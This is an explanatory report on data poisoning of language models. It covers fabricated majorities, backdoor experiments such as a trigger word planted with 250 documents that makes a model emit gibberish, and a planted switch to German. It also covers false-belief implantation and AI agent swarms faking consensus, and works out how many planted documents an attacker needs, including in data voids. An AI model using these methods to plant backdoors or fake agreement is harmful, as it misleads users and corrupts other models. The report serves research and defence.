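# Data poisoning and fabricated consensus in training data: can language models tell a false majority from a true one?

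## How repeated text becomes what a model says

Data poisoning means placing text in a language model's training data to change what the trained model does. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish and the same question often has conflicting answers. One person using such a model can now write thousands of articles, comments and forum posts that make a single claim in different words and under different names. The result is a *fabricated majority*, a set of documents that outnumber the rest on a question and look independent but come from one actor or source. It gives readers the impression of wide agreement, a *synthetic consensus*. Whether a model can discount a fabricated majority depends on how conflicting texts affect it during training.

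### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, short strings of characters that may be words or pieces of words. For example, the name DEEPSEEK splits into D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the sequence and repeating the calculation.

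The *training corpus* is the text from which the model learns. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each token of the corpus from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to lower the cross-entropy loss. At each position, whether the text is true or false, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1 and 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for a probability of 0.5, and it grows without limit as the probability nears zero.

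Suppose that 100 documents are identical up to their last token, where 70 say A and 30 say B. A model that gives A the probability q, and B the rest, has an average loss of

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which equals zero at q = 0.7. Any other value costs more:

| Probability given to A | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
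| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

A model that assigns nearly all its probability to A has a low loss on 70 documents, but its loss on the other 30 is so high that its total loss is greater than if it had assigned the two answers equal probability.

The same holds for any number of answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) expresses cross-entropy as a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data and is zero only when the two agree. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, expresses the best possible prediction as the number of times a given token follows a context in the corpus, divided by the number of times that context occurs. *Frequency matching* means giving each answer the probability with which it occurs in the corpus.

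The answer users see also depends on how the chatbot picks each token. A chatbot that samples, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability, answers A about 70 times in 100. A chatbot that always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) answers A every time. With greedy decoding, 51 documents would have had the same effect as 70, and 49 would have had none. In real models the threshold is less sharp. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems with contradictory solutions. The model gave the false solution the higher likelihood in 72% of test pairs when 60% of the texts followed one consistent false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% of the texts did.

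### What the idealised case leaves out

Pretrained models match corpus frequencies to a degree. Izzo compared the predictions of the Pythia models, an open family of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with counts from their training corpus, and found almost perfect agreement on 20% of a sample balanced by length and frequency. Most of the close matches were boilerplate and code with only one continuation in the corpus. The fit was poor for common strings with many different continuations. Among strings that occurred at least 10,000 times, the gap between prediction and corpus frequency tended to grow as the continuations became more varied (a rank correlation of 0.81 in the largest model), although it was smaller for longer inputs. A contested question is more like these varied strings than like boilerplate, so 0.7 is better read as the value training pushes a model towards than as a forecast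 for any given model.

Documents on a real question also never have identical text before the answer, and the model predicts from all of that text. It can give A a high probability after the opening of a medical journal article and a low one after the opening of a forum post. A source can therefore affect the prediction if signs of it appear in the text. But the training objective takes no account of reliability. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that pretraining raises the probability of all sentences in the corpus alike, and that a model may end up giving several answers at random or the most frequent one. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that when facts conflict, models learn more readily from formal text and text with fewer spelling errors, and that this tendency grows with model size.

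Other facts in the corpus can also affect the model's answer. Krestnikov gave each problem one correct solution and one random error, so a model that only matched frequencies would put half of its probability on the correct solution. The 86-million-parameter model put 59% there. A model also has too little capacity to store a separate count for every string, so it shares what it learns between similar contexts. Izzo found that for strings that occurred only once or twice, the models often spread their probability over many plausible continuations and ignored the one in the corpus.

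*Post-training*, the later training on chosen examples and feedback, turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It could weaken or strengthen the majority answer in a 70/30 split. According to Kalai and colleagues, it reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories picked up from the corpus. But it also disturbs the match between probability and frequency. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, merged those with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris") and checked whether answers with a 70% share were right 70% of the time. This was roughly true of pretrained models that answered directly, but not of models tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. One reason, given in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), is that the reward models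 used to score answers during this stage tend to give confident ones higher scores, whether right or wrong. This could turn a narrow majority into a firm answer even before greedy decoding does.

Good calibration does not protect a model against poisoning. A well-calibrated model's confidence tracks the truth only if its training corpus does, and a fabricated majority makes the corpus misleading.

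### From web page to model

A model is affected by how often a text appears in its finished training corpus, which differs greatly from how often it appears on the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each step from web to corpus for a fully open model. The team extracted the text from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave 252.6 billion documents. They then used simple rules to remove blocklisted sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion.

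Deduplication came next. Deleting exact copies reduced the pool to 12.8 billion documents, deleting near copies (such as the same article under a different header) reduced it to 9.8 billion, and cutting long repeated passages reduced it to 9.7 billion. If an attacker pastes one article on a thousand sites, deduplication leaves roughly one document. But a thousand articles that make the same claim in different words can all remain, because the software compares strings of characters rather than claims.

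Ettinger and colleagues then sorted the pool by topic and scored it for quality with a classifier. The classifier's positive examples were mostly questions with answers and conversations with chatbots, and its negative examples were general web text, so a high score means that a text resembles the positive examples and is only weak evidence of accuracy. The team used the scores and experiments on small models to decide how much of each kind of text to include in the final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of which was web pages. They repeated some text on purpose. A collection of mathematical pages containing 34 billion tokens supplied 152 billion tokens of the mix, so each page appeared between four and five times on average. The developer therefore also sets the frequencies that the model learns to match.

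Pretraining on this mix used most of the computation. It was followed by a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, then training on long documents, and finally post-training.

*Poison inclusion* is the probability that text planted on the web ends up in a finished training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, break it into three factors: the chance that an outsider can place text on a page, the chance that the crawler and extraction software keep that text, and the chance that the filters let it pass.

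### Training and retrieval

Text can also affect a chatbot's answers without changing the model. In *retrieval*, the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. A page can affect answers as soon as the search tool finds it, and stops when the tool no longer returns it. Text used in training takes months to affect answers, and its effect lasts until later training changes the model's parameters.

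The number of documents also matters differently on the two routes. In training, each surviving document adds to the count. In retrieval, only a handful of documents fit into the input, so search ranking matters more than the total number of documents. The vulnerable cases are *data voids*, questions on which so little reliable text exists that a few documents dominate. *LLM grooming*, the mass publication of text for language models to pick up, can target either route.

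When retrieved text contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may follow either one. Earlier research reviewed in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that models often keep to the learned answer when the input merely asserts a contradiction. But when the input is a whole coherent passage, models almost inevitably give the passage's answer, according to *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025). Still, putting a fact in the input is not simply equivalent to training on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model treat false facts in its input like facts from pretraining. The method came close to training on each fact separately in some tests and fell short in others.

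### Backdoors, belief manipulation, fabricated majorities and model collapse

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe a model that answered normally unless the question contained a particular string, which made it produce gibberish. *Belief manipulation* needs no trigger. The same researchers trained a model that told anyone who asked that California is larger than Texas.

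A fabricated majority is defined by where its documents come from. If one company writes 70 of the 100 reviews that compare its printer with a rival's, and signs them with 70 invented names, those reviews form a fabricated majority. Everything they say about the printers could be true, because the deception is in making the reviewers appear independent.

*Model collapse*, the loss of quality and rare content when developers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models, requires no attacker. Suppose 1% of documents give a correct answer and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. If the next model learns only from 100 documents sampled from the first, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of them contains the answer. In that case, if the next model also matches the frequencies in its training data, it would give the answer a probability of zero, and no later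 model trained the same way could recover it.

### What it means for a model to believe something

Researchers who write that a model "believes" a claim may be measuring any of several things, and these measures can disagree. The simplest is the probability the model gives to a completion. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave a higher probability to a sentence expressing a preference for HP printers over Epson ones than to the reverse. Graf and colleagues also compared sentences that differed only in the positions of the names. This method detects small shifts in probability, but both sentences may be so improbable that the model would never write either.

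A second measure is the answer the model writes when asked. Krestnikov trained an 86-million-parameter model on correct solutions and random errors. The model gave the correct solution the higher likelihood in 87.4% of pairs, but wrote a correct answer to only 52.8% of problems.

The strictest test is whether the model still gives the answer after a user objects or asks it to check the evidence, or in a task where the claim matters but nobody mentions it. A model that only echoes a common sentence could pass the two earlier tests and fail this one. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply models absorb false facts implanted through synthetic documents.

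### Five views and the questions between them

One view is that models absorb whatever the corpus repeats most, so whoever writes most of the documents on a question determines the answer. Another is that an attacker does not need a majority, because a few hundred documents (250 in the best-known experiment) can plant a behaviour in models of very different sizes. A third view, which conflicts with both, is that models learn from cues in the text which sources to trust, and can discount unreliable ones even when they are numerous. A fourth is that the main danger is ordinary machine-written text, which makes models lose rare facts even without an attacker. Sceptics reply that the danger is overstated, because little planted text reaches models and even less changes their answers.

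These views differ on how much planted text makes it into a model, whether a consistent falsehood is harder to reject than scattered errors, and whether a model sticks to what it learned from repetition once someone disputes it. They also differ on whether any learner could tell a false majority from a true one, given a proof that text alone can be ambiguous, and on which defences would help.

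## The case that models learn whatever is repeated most

The simplest of the five views is that a model answers a question with whichever claim dominates the training text on that question. This follows from frequency matching and greedy decoding. Improving the model doesn't prevent this, because a better model is one that predicts its training text more closely.

On this view, an attacker needs to dominate only the text on one question. If n documents give the true answer, the attacker needs np/(1 − p) false ones to make up a share p of the total. Reaching 60% against 10,000 true documents takes 15,000 false ones, which is a large operation. Against 20 true documents it takes 30, which one person with a chatbot could write in a day. Obscure people, small companies and new products would be the easiest targets.

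### How repetition adds up

Repetition matters only if a model retains something from each exposure. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by adding invented facts to the training data of OLMo, an open model. They resumed training from copies of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions saved partway through pretraining, using the original data. Into some batches (the sets of texts a model processes between parameter updates), they inserted passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times but were reworded each time, and others appeared only once.

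Each exposure to the fact immediately raised the probability the model assigned to it, which then fell as training moved on to other text. Identical copies raised it more than paraphrases did, but their effect faded faster, and the two were about level by the end of the measurement. After training on paraphrases, the model also completed a reworded sentence almost as well as the original, and completing a reworded sentence is closer to what a user's question requires. An attacker who rewords every document to get past deduplication therefore seems to lose little of the effect on the model.

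The fading followed a regular curve. If R is the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak, then between steps t₁ and t₂

R falls by about a · log(t₂/t₁).

The model thus loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The constant *a* measures how fast the model forgets. For the 7-billion-parameter model midway through pretraining, the constant was 0.25 for identical copies and 0.21 for paraphrases when tested on the original wording.

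A simplified calculation shows why the interval between exposures matters. Suppose each exposure adds one unit to the logarithm of a claim's probability, and a fraction f of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. After many exposures, the gain approaches 1/(1 − f) units. It levels off at 2 units if half survives each interval, and at 10 units if 90% survives. If nothing survives, every exposure starts from zero, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues use the term *learnability threshold* for the interval beyond which a model cannot accumulate a fact, and suggest that it explains why models fail to learn rare facts. They estimated the threshold by extending their fitted curves, and they expect the real one to vary with the type of fact.

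Longer pretraining did not make OLMo gain more from each exposure to an invented fact, but the larger model gained more than the smaller one. If false claims about real things behave the same way, fewer planted documents would shift a larger model by the same amount. The experiment does not test this, because nothing in OLMo's training data contradicted the invented facts. It shows how a single claim gains probability, but not which of two conflicting claims a model would favor.

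### What document counts predict

Repetition also affects what trained models know. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For a question asking which city Dante was born in, the relevant documents were those that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

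Human annotators who had the background text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. The researchers also tested for cause and effect by training a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those that had few. The counts of relevant documents are rough. When the researchers read 300 of the documents counted as relevant, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

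In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, so larger models did not look like a remedy. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B still declined from popular to obscure subjects, and that GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions correctly even about the popular ones. GPT-4's post-training had not removed its dependence on frequency. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how much current models know.

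Retrieval made a larger difference. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose most on the rarest facts, and the relation between document count and accuracy reversed.

A document that mentions two names need not make any claim about them. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate the effect of a statement from the effect of names appearing together. They studied 32 models of the BERT type, which fill in a blank in a sentence, and estimated three influences on the word a model chooses:

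| Influence on the prediction | Effect in BERT-base (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The exact sentence occurred in the training data | 2.95 |
| The word is the one most often found with that phrasing | 12.42 |
| The word is the one most often found with that subject | 18.54 |

Retraining the models on altered data would have cost too much, so the researchers drew a causal graph of how a corpus could affect a prediction and compared closely matched cases. In one comparison, they looked at the names that appear most often and second most often with a subject. They included sentences where the name that usually appears with the subject is the wrong answer. When a sentence said that Paris is *not* the capital of a country left blank, the model still filled in France.

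This complicates the idea of a majority, because if shared mentions alone raise an answer's probability, articles that debunk a false claim may strengthen it by repeating the same names. The estimates rest on an untestable assumption that the causal graph omits nothing that affects both the corpus statistics and the prediction. They also come from small models trained on Wikipedia and books. Later models train on far more text and predict the next token from everything before it, which may make them more sensitive to a word like "not". Post-training may also weaken the reliance on shared mentions, but Elazar and colleagues tested only pretrained models. Kandpal and colleagues' results from larger models give the estimates some support. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either name alone did not predict accuracy.

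### When the common answer is wrong

The main objection to this evidence is that true claims are usually also the most common ones. Most people who write about Dante's birthplace name the right city. A model that follows the majority will do well on such questions, but so will one that identifies true claims some other way. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that contained the right answer but not those that contained a rival one, and their retraining experiment removed true documents without adding false ones. A well-documented fact also comes with many related facts, such as Dante's exile from Florence, that make the right answer easier to predict. The rise in accuracy with document count therefore cannot show that a model would follow a false majority, since testing that requires cases in which the common answer is wrong.

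Popular misconceptions are one such case. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They call a model's false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it is likely under the model's training distribution. The best model they tested, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

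Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on questions of the same form that did not involve misconceptions, so the form does not explain the decline. The result fits the view that models learn whatever is repeated most, since a model that imitates its corpus more closely is also more likely to repeat its common errors.

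This is still indirect evidence. The researchers tried to write questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. They wrote a first batch, removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and used what they had learned to write another 380. The 58% therefore doesn't show how often GPT-3 was wrong on ordinary questions. The benchmark also doesn't include counts of how often each misconception and its correction appear in the training data. Many pages about broken mirrors, for example, explain that the belief is a superstition. The false answer could be in the minority across the training data and still be the most common one in text that resembles a casual question.

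Lin and colleagues proposed training on objectives other than imitating web text, and later developers did so. Models released soon after TruthfulQA, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had post-trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could look things up, did better but remained well below the human score. Kalai and colleagues noted that post-training reduces some common misconceptions. But it can target only misconceptions that the developer's examples or feedback cover, directly or through similar cases. The benchmark's questions have also been public since 2021, so later models may have learned the answers. A high score today would not show that a model can resist a new falsehood that nobody has corrected.

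### Changing the share of false text

A more direct test varies how much of the text is false and keeps the questions the same. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) paired the true, well-established answer to each question with a plausible false one. GPT-5 proposed the false answers and the researchers checked them. One pair was Paris and Marseille for the capital of France, and another was puck and ball for the rubber object that hockey players hit. They then produced passages that gave one answer or the other in the style of social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news reports, forum posts and academic prose. The full dataset covers 212 items, and the training experiments used 52 of them.

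The researchers took four pretrained versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and trained them further on these passages alone. Developers use this kind of training, called *continual pretraining*, to update models with new text. In separate runs, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the passages were false. The researchers classed each answer as correct, as the planted falsehood, or as ambiguous if it matched neither.

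| False passages in the training text | Answers that gave the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% and 100% | over 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model |

According to the abstract, "moderate" poisoning of 50 to 100% flips more than 55% of responses. But the results exceed 55% only at 90% and 100% poisoning, where few or no true passages remained. At 50% poisoning, about 30% of answers were false.

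The share of ambiguous answers stayed between about 25% and 35%, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones. Without the ambiguous answers, the results at the two lower ratios come close to frequency matching. In the 3-billion-parameter model at the 10% ratio, 8% of answers were false and 64% were correct, so 11% of the unambiguous answers were false. At the 50% ratio, the ranges for all four models imply a figure between 36% and 51%.

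Models often kept their preferences over long stretches of training and then switched quickly. When all the text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. The paper gives this as 100,000 tokens, but at its stated 1,024 tokens per step, the total would be about a million. Churina and colleagues conclude that a model's belief does not change smoothly with exposure. However, they recorded each preference as either correct or false, and the steady gains that Chang and colleagues measured allow another explanation. The false answer may gain probability gradually, while the recorded preference changes only when the false answer becomes more probable than the true one.

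Answers about concrete, widely known facts shifted more than answers about specialised or dated ones. This is a problem for the simplest version of the view, in which a model adds up all the text it was trained on. That text must have named Paris as the capital of France far more often than it stated any obscure fact, so the answer "Paris" should have been harder to change. Recent text seems to have had more influence than old text.

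Some of the original knowledge remained, however. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the preference for the false answer emerged mainly in the last 12 of the 36 layers that process its input. Copying internal activations from an unpoisoned version into a poisoned model restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Early in training, the poisoned models could also generate explanations for their false answers, such as that helium has the atomic number 4 because its nucleus contains four protons. After more training, they still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into repetition.

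The effect of the English training text carried over only partly to Russian. The researchers asked the same questions in both languages, with translations by a native speaker. The models gave fewer correct answers in both languages as training went on. In English they increasingly gave the planted falsehood, but in Russian they gave more ambiguous answers and did not reliably adopt the falsehood.

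Churina and colleagues also attribute a loss of common-sense reasoning to the poisoning, but their control casts doubt on this for the model they compared. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, fell from 0.529 to an average between 0.367 and 0.408, depending on the poisoning ratio, which is a drop of 0.12 to 0.16. Continual pretraining without false passages lowered the score by 0.15 to 0.17 by the later stages. Narrow training seems to have caused the drop, whether or not the text was true.

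The experiment partly answers the main objection. These models could already answer correctly, yet most of their responses switched to the false answers when false passages outnumbered true ones nine to one. Krestnikov's small models, trained from scratch, also came to prefer a consistent false rule when 60% or 80% of their training texts followed it.

But the conditions favoured the falsehood. The models were trained on several hundred passages about each of the 52 items and almost no other text. In a real update, the same passages would be a tiny part of billions of tokens. Each training step used only 4 passages, compared with 2,048 sequences in OLMo's normal training, and Chang and colleagues found that smaller batches produce larger gains per exposure and faster forgetting. The models were not trained on clean text after the poisoned passages, so it is unclear how much of the effect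 would have lasted. True and false passages also came in the same five styles and contained no sign of which were reliable, so a model that had learned to give some sources more weight than others could not have done so here.

### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

If repetition can change a model's answer, it matters who could produce enough of it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, that language models have removed the main limit on campaigns that repeat a claim at scale, human labour. Their term "swarm" means a large group of AI agents, programs that can plan and act with little supervision, controlled by one operator. The agents would pose as thousands of different people, join existing communities, adjust their messages to the reactions they get and remain active for months or years. Platforms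 usually find coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent, so agents that each write in their own style and at their own times would be harder to detect, much as paraphrased documents are harder to remove through deduplication.

The authors expect swarms to have two effects relevant to fabricated majorities. The first is synthetic consensus among people. Many people judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think, and a swarm could create the appearance of majority agreement within days. A crowd often judges better than a single expert, but only if its members judge independently, and a thousand accounts run by one operator supply only one opinion. The second effect is contamination of training data. Swarms would fill the web with invented conversations, developers would collect them, and the next round of training would build the false claims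 into new models.

Much of this is prediction. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with language models changed firmly held beliefs, and studies in which generative tools greatly increased propaganda output without making it less credible. They also point to AI-generated deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, and to entirely fabricated news outlets. None of these is a swarm of the kind they describe. Their best-documented coordinated campaign failed. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues blame manual work, crude messages and slow adjustment, all of which AI could change. That inference is reasonable, but no field evidence yet shows that a swarm would succeed where the Russian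 operation failed.

The evidence for contaminated training data is even thinner. The article describes the process as though it already happens, but cites only one work, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), on jailbreak-tuning, in which someone fine-tunes a model on chosen examples to weaken its refusals. That work does not measure whether invented conversations on the open web reach a pretraining corpus or change what a model says.

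But the 2016 failure is weak evidence against this second route. The Russian operation needed people to read its posts, and few did. A training corpus can include a page that hardly anyone has visited, and that page affects the loss as much as a popular page of the same length. An operation such as the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites could therefore influence a model without persuading any readers, if enough of its pages get through collection and filtering.

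## The case that a few hundred documents are enough

If models follow the majority, an attacker has to outnumber the genuine documents on a question. But security researchers who study backdoors have found that a few hundred documents can plant a behaviour, however large the rest of the corpus is. Earlier experiments set the amount of poison as a percentage of the corpus, which made large models look hard to attack, because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion, more than most attackers could place. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger corpus gives no protection.

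### The 250-document experiment

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for dividing computing power between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times.

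Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. The researchers tested this by having each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. Text was visibly damaged once perplexity rose by 50.

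With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

Anthropic's published curves for the four model sizes were nearly the same with 500 documents but spread out with 250. In the 250-document case, the smallest model was the least affected, even though its corpus had the highest concentration of poison. It ended with an increase of about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the larger models.

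Larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text they train on. The additional runs help to separate these effects because they changed the amount of text and kept the model the same. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after seeing about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trained on half the standard amount of text, the standard amount or double. This is the most direct evidence that clean text does not dilute the attack, though it covers only a fourfold range in the amount of text.

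### Other attacks and the limits of the number

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a copy saved halfway through, and varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. But when they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate parameter updates on poisoned text to learn the behaviour.

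The figure of 250 documents does not apply to this attack. In one test, the researchers trained three checkpoints from different points in pretraining on batches of only poisoned text. All three switched language reliably after four batches (about 4,000 poisoned sequences, at 1,024 per batch), however much clean text they had seen before. Part of the difference may come from packing so much poison into each update. "Near-constant" means that the number needed for a given attack changes little with the size of the corpus, not that 250 documents can plant any behaviour.

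The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning on chosen examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, made a larger difference than dataset size. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

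Further clean training weakened the backdoors, but at very different speeds. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly with more clean pretraining, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of steps, much as Chang and colleagues found for invented facts. How the poison had been spread could also affect how quickly a model lost the behaviour, even between two models that both switched language almost every time after poisoning. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, the 100,000 clean examples that followed reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

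Training against the planted behaviour worked much faster. After Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the attack's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But these examples targeted the behaviour that the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted would have to hope that general safety training covers it.

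Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a deployed system. They also don't know whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Anthropic adds that the trend may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into a corpus. It also points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

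The experiment also did not test false beliefs, so its number may not hold for false claims. Souly and colleagues list belief manipulation among the attacks that other researchers have tried, but they chose language switching because it is easy to measure. Graf and colleagues still use 250 documents as a target when they estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to reach, although the attack in their own training experiments changes a model's preference between brands.

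### Why the rest of the corpus hardly matters

The result may seem to contradict frequency matching, since gibberish made up 0.00016% of the corpus and the model produced it almost every time. But a model matches frequencies separately for each context. If F documents continue a context with the planted text and T documents continue it differently, the matching probability is

F / (F + T).

Poisoned documents are a tiny minority of the corpus, but they make up nearly all of the text in which the trigger appears, because almost no clean text contains it. Adding 200 billion tokens of clean text doesn't change this, because those tokens follow other contexts.

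This ratio is only the probability that training pushes a model towards. It would be 1 even with a single poisoned document, but the attack failed with 100 documents. The number of documents determines whether the model gets close to that probability before training ends. The share and the number of poisoned documents therefore matter for different reasons, and Souly and colleagues could vary the number while the relevant share stayed at nearly 100%.

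For a contested fact, the number of documents an attacker needs depends on how many honest documents answer the same question. Suppose an attacker publishes 250 documents with a false answer, and all of them enter the corpus. If 20 honest documents answer the question, the false answer has a share of 250/270, or 93%. If 20,000 do, its share is 250/20,250, or 1.2%. With greedy decoding, a chatbot would give the false answer in the first case and the true one in the second. To change the answer in the second case, the attacker would need more than 20,000 documents.

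Now suppose that the developer collects 20 times as much clean text, and that the honest documents on each question increase in proportion:

| | Trigger | Obscure question | Well-covered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted documents | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Competing documents | 0 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Planted share | 100% | 93% | 1.2% |
| Planted share with 20 times as much clean text | 100% | 38% | 0.06% |

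A larger training set made no difference to the backdoor, but it turns the attacker's majority on the obscure question into a minority, provided the larger crawl finds more honest documents. For a little-known person or a new product, it may find none. In such a data void, the false answer would keep its 93% majority as the training set grew, much as the backdoor kept working.

The calculation also treats all documents as equally relevant to the prediction, which they rarely are. A user's question may resemble the planted documents more closely than the honest ones, and an attacker can make this more likely by writing the planted documents in the form of the expected question. The relevant share is then the one among texts that resemble the question, where 250 documents could form a majority even if thousands of others mention the fact in passing.

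### Experiments on planted beliefs

Zhang and colleagues directly tested belief manipulation in pretraining. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with up to 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They wrote 100 comparisons, 50 between competing products (such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video) and 50 factual ones, for which the planted answer was always wrong (such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest). They used 40 of each comparison's 50 questions in the training dialogues and kept the other 10 for testing.

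The poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts, and a bias remained after post-training. The effect of a falsehood about Everest shows that poison can work on well-documented subjects. But the dose was far larger than 250 documents. At 0.1%, the poison comes to about 100 million tokens, or a million for each comparison. The researchers had only 4,000 different exchanges of a question and a short answer, so each must have appeared hundreds of times to produce that many tokens. The web also contains plenty of text about Everest but perhaps very little that asks whether Mont Blanc is taller, so the planted dialogues may well have made up most of the texts resembling the test questions.

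Zhang and colleagues tested belief manipulation only at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The gibberish backdoor was the only attack they tested at lower rates, and it still worked after post-training when 0.001% of tokens were poisoned. That result doesn't show how little poisoned data would be enough to instill a false belief.

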